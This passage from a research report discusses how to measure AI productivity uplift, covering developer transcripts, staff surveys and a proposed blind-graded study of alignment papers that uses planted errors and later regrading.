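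The ban provides good evidence because developers didn't choose when to lose the model. But the title is too strong, because the share of changes merged is a poor measure of finished work. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developer who wrote the change also merged it 95% of the time, and 90% of the changes had no approval from anyone else. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already merging about 93% of their changes within a week, so a better model could have raised that figure by 7 points at most.

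The measure also counts a one-line fix and a major new feature equally. If developers gave Fable 5 bigger jobs, they could have achieved more without merging more often. And when access returned, only 27% of their changes named Fable 5, which means much of the work in the "available" period came from other models.

People other than the author can be much harder to satisfy. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. An uplift study therefore needs someone other than the user to decide what counts as finished, even for code.

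### What work transcripts can show

Transcripts of people's sessions with AI agents are cheaper than a trial, because people produce them anyway. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code. For each person and day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows of the day in which the person typed at least one message. To estimate the time without AI, it had GPT-5 read a condensed version of each transcript and judge how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed. METR instructed GPT-5 to count only successful work and to leave out abandoned tasks and trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

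The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR considers this a soft upper bound on their uplift.

People use AI for some work they wouldn't otherwise do. When METR asked one staff member about eight pieces of work, they said they would have skipped three and a half of them without AI. Those made up about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

GPT-5 also seems to overestimate how long work takes people. METR compared 34 staff estimates with the model's, which were typically within a factor of two or three but mostly too high. The model tends to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also bases its estimates on a general software engineer, whereas staff mostly do work they specialise in and are faster at it.

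These errors can account for most of a large measured speed-up. Suppose the transcripts show a factor of 4, GPT-5's estimates are twice as high as they should be, and 47% of the work is work nobody would have done by hand. An hour with AI then replaces only about 1.06 hours of work the person would have done anyway (4 ÷ 2 × 0.53) and produces some extra work of uncertain value.

The transcripts also leave out work other than coding. Someone who spends four hours coding at 4x and four hours in meetings has saved time on only half their work. METR calls the bound "soft" because a person could gain even more from AI outside coding, for instance in a chat window, though it doubts that these seven people did.

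When METR asked several staff to estimate how much Claude Code had sped up a few days of their work, every estimate was lower than the figure from their transcripts. So estimating speed-up from transcripts doesn't correct for people's optimism. But METR's staff may have been unusually cautious, as in its larger survey.

Transcripts show how people work, which a trial can miss. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. METR's trials had developers work on one task at a time, so they may understate how much AI can help someone who runs several agents. But the extra tasks may be less valuable, and seven people are too few to show that running more agents causes the gain.

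Epoch AI has also used AI judges to estimate how long engineers' output would have taken by hand. It likewise treats the result as an upper bound, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. METR suggests testing the transcript method against a randomised trial. If their results differed by a consistent factor, a company could monitor regularly with transcripts and run an expensive trial only occasionally to check that the factor still held.

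### Asking better survey questions

For staff surveys, METR recommends that AI companies define exactly what they want people to estimate and ask about value instead of speed. Questions about value are harder to answer than "how much faster are you?", but low-value extra work is less likely to inflate the answers.

METR also recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much employees gain from AI. They may be less biased than the people using the tools, and are closer to decisions about whether AI is worth its cost. But they could be wrong in other ways, especially if they approved the spending or see only the work that succeeded. A company could ask both groups and look at where their answers differ.

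Attaching consequences to the answers would also help. METR's survey asked how much pay people would give up to keep AI for a month, but nobody lost access. METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, which would give everyone a reason to answer carefully. If the company chose those people at random, it could also compare their work with everyone else's, as in a small trial.

### A possible study of conceptual work

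In other fields or for other purposes, researchers have tried most of the parts that a study of uplift on conceptual alignment research would need. The design below combines those parts, and nobody seems to have run it as a whole.

Forty alignment researchers would each write two short papers on set questions, such as what a good score on honesty tests shows about a model in a position to do serious harm. They would have 16 working hours for each paper. Separate coin flips would decide which paper they wrote with AI and which they wrote first. Because each researcher would work both with and without AI, differences in skill would largely cancel out.

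| Part | What it would detect | Main cost | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | AI's effect, apart from the skill of the people who choose to use it | Two days of paid work without AI per researcher | Some people may refuse, or use AI secretly |
| Authors' estimates, recorded before grading | How far authors misjudge what AI did for them | A few minutes per paper | Making an estimate may change how people work |
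| Graders who don't know whether the author used AI | Differences in quality, without prejudice for or against AI | About two hours per paper for each grader | Graders may recognise AI's style or share a blind spot |
| Planted errors | How many flaws the graders miss | Experts' time to create the errors, and more papers to grade | AI's own errors may be harder to find |
| Regrading months later, or after someone has tried the idea | Flaws that a first reading misses | A long wait, and perhaps 100 hours of follow-up per paper | Some flaws may never come to light |

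At $150 an hour, writing the papers would cost $192,000, and having two experts grade each one would cost another $48,000. Following up all 80 papers for 100 hours each would cost $1.2 million, so the study would probably have to follow up only a random sample.

#### Turning grades into an uplift

Conceptual work has no definite end point, so timing it doesn't make much sense. A difference in grades doesn't measure uplift either, because a score of 0.6 doesn't mean twice as much progress as 0.3. METR's fixed-task pilot suggests a solution. Authors could submit a draft every four hours, and the researchers could find when the AI-assisted drafts reached the average grade of the finished papers written without AI. If that took 10 hours and the papers written without AI took 16, the uplift would be 1.6.

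This would make grading about four times as expensive. Each grader should see only one draft of any paper, since an argument may seem better the second time.

Before seeing any grades, authors would predict the grade for each of their papers and estimate how much AI had helped. A mismatch with the graders' assessments would be harder to interpret than in METR's 2025 trial, which compared estimates with recorded times. If authors believe that AI improved their papers but graders see no improvement, the graders could be wrong.

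#### Keeping the graders blind

Hiding the author's name may not stop graders from recognizing which papers involved AI, because experts who rated short critiques for Cooper and colleagues could often tell when a model had written one. An uplift study could test this by asking graders to guess which papers involved AI and checking whether they did better than chance. An editor could also rewrite every paper in the same style, though this might add or remove mistakes.

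AI judges would be much cheaper, but they aren't reliable enough to replace people. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that decided whether a client would accept a model's work. Its developers adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier systems matched human judges' 3.3%. It then badly overestimated how much of two newer models' work people would accept.

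Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another of METR's tests, METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful. Expert graders can evidently reject AI work when they see its faults, but work whose faults they can't see is a harder problem.

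#### Using planted errors to correct the grades

To estimate how many faults graders miss, the researchers would add known errors to copies of some papers and mix them in with the rest. They would also need some papers that experts had checked very closely, to see how often graders reject sound work. They could then estimate

flawed share = (share rejected − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

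Suppose graders reject 20% of papers written with AI and 20% of papers written without it, so the two groups look equally sound. In both groups, they wrongly reject 10% of sound papers. But they catch 60% of planted errors in papers written without AI and only 36% in papers written with it, perhaps because the AI's writing is more persuasive. The true share of flawed papers is then 20% without AI and about 38% with it.

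This could remove much of the uplift. If researchers reach the same grade 1.6 times as fast, but only 62% of their papers are sound instead of 80%, they produce sound papers only about 1.2 times as fast. This calculation also assumes that flawed papers do no harm, but they could mislead other researchers.

Precise estimates would require many planted errors. With 50 in AI-assisted papers, a measured catch rate of 36% could easily mean a true rate anywhere from 23% to 49%, so the flawed share could be anywhere from 25% to 79%. With 400, the range narrows to between 33% and 47%, but at one error per paper, a single grader would need 800 hours to read them all. Planting several errors in each paper would take less reading time, though a grader who finds one will probably look harder for the rest.

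The researchers also have to invent the errors, and may invent ones that people find easy to spot. Mistakes from real AI work that reviewers initially missed would be more realistic. But somebody eventually found those mistakes too, so the true catch rate could still be lower than the measured one.

#### Grading again later

A new group of experts would grade the papers again after perhaps six months, without seeing the original grades. Ratings of AI-generated ideas about language processing fell once researchers had carried them out. A purely conceptual paper can't be tested this way, but another researcher could spend time trying to use it. For example, if the paper proposes a definition of scheming, the researcher could apply it to twenty new cases and see whether it gives sensible answers.

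Evaluators should randomly choose which papers to follow up. Choosing them based on the attention they attract would favor well-known authors and fashionable topics.

A mistake may still go unnoticed as time passes, particularly if the second group of graders trained in the same field and accepts the same assumptions. The researchers could recruit graders who disagree about those assumptions, or ask someone from another field to look for arguments that the experts take for granted, but neither would help with a mistake that everyone makes.

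To find out how serious this problem is, the researchers could first run the whole study on a subject where right answers exist. They could have non-specialists grade papers on a technical question in statistics, while specialists separately work out which papers are right. Bowkis and colleagues recommend this test for oversight methods.

If the non-specialists' grades implied an uplift of 1.6 and the specialists' grades implied 1.1, the researchers could test whether planted errors and regrading closed the gap. If the gap remained, there would be little reason to trust the same method on alignment questions. Even if it closed, a company would have to assume that alignment experts make roughly the same kinds of mistakes about alignment that non-specialists make about statistics.
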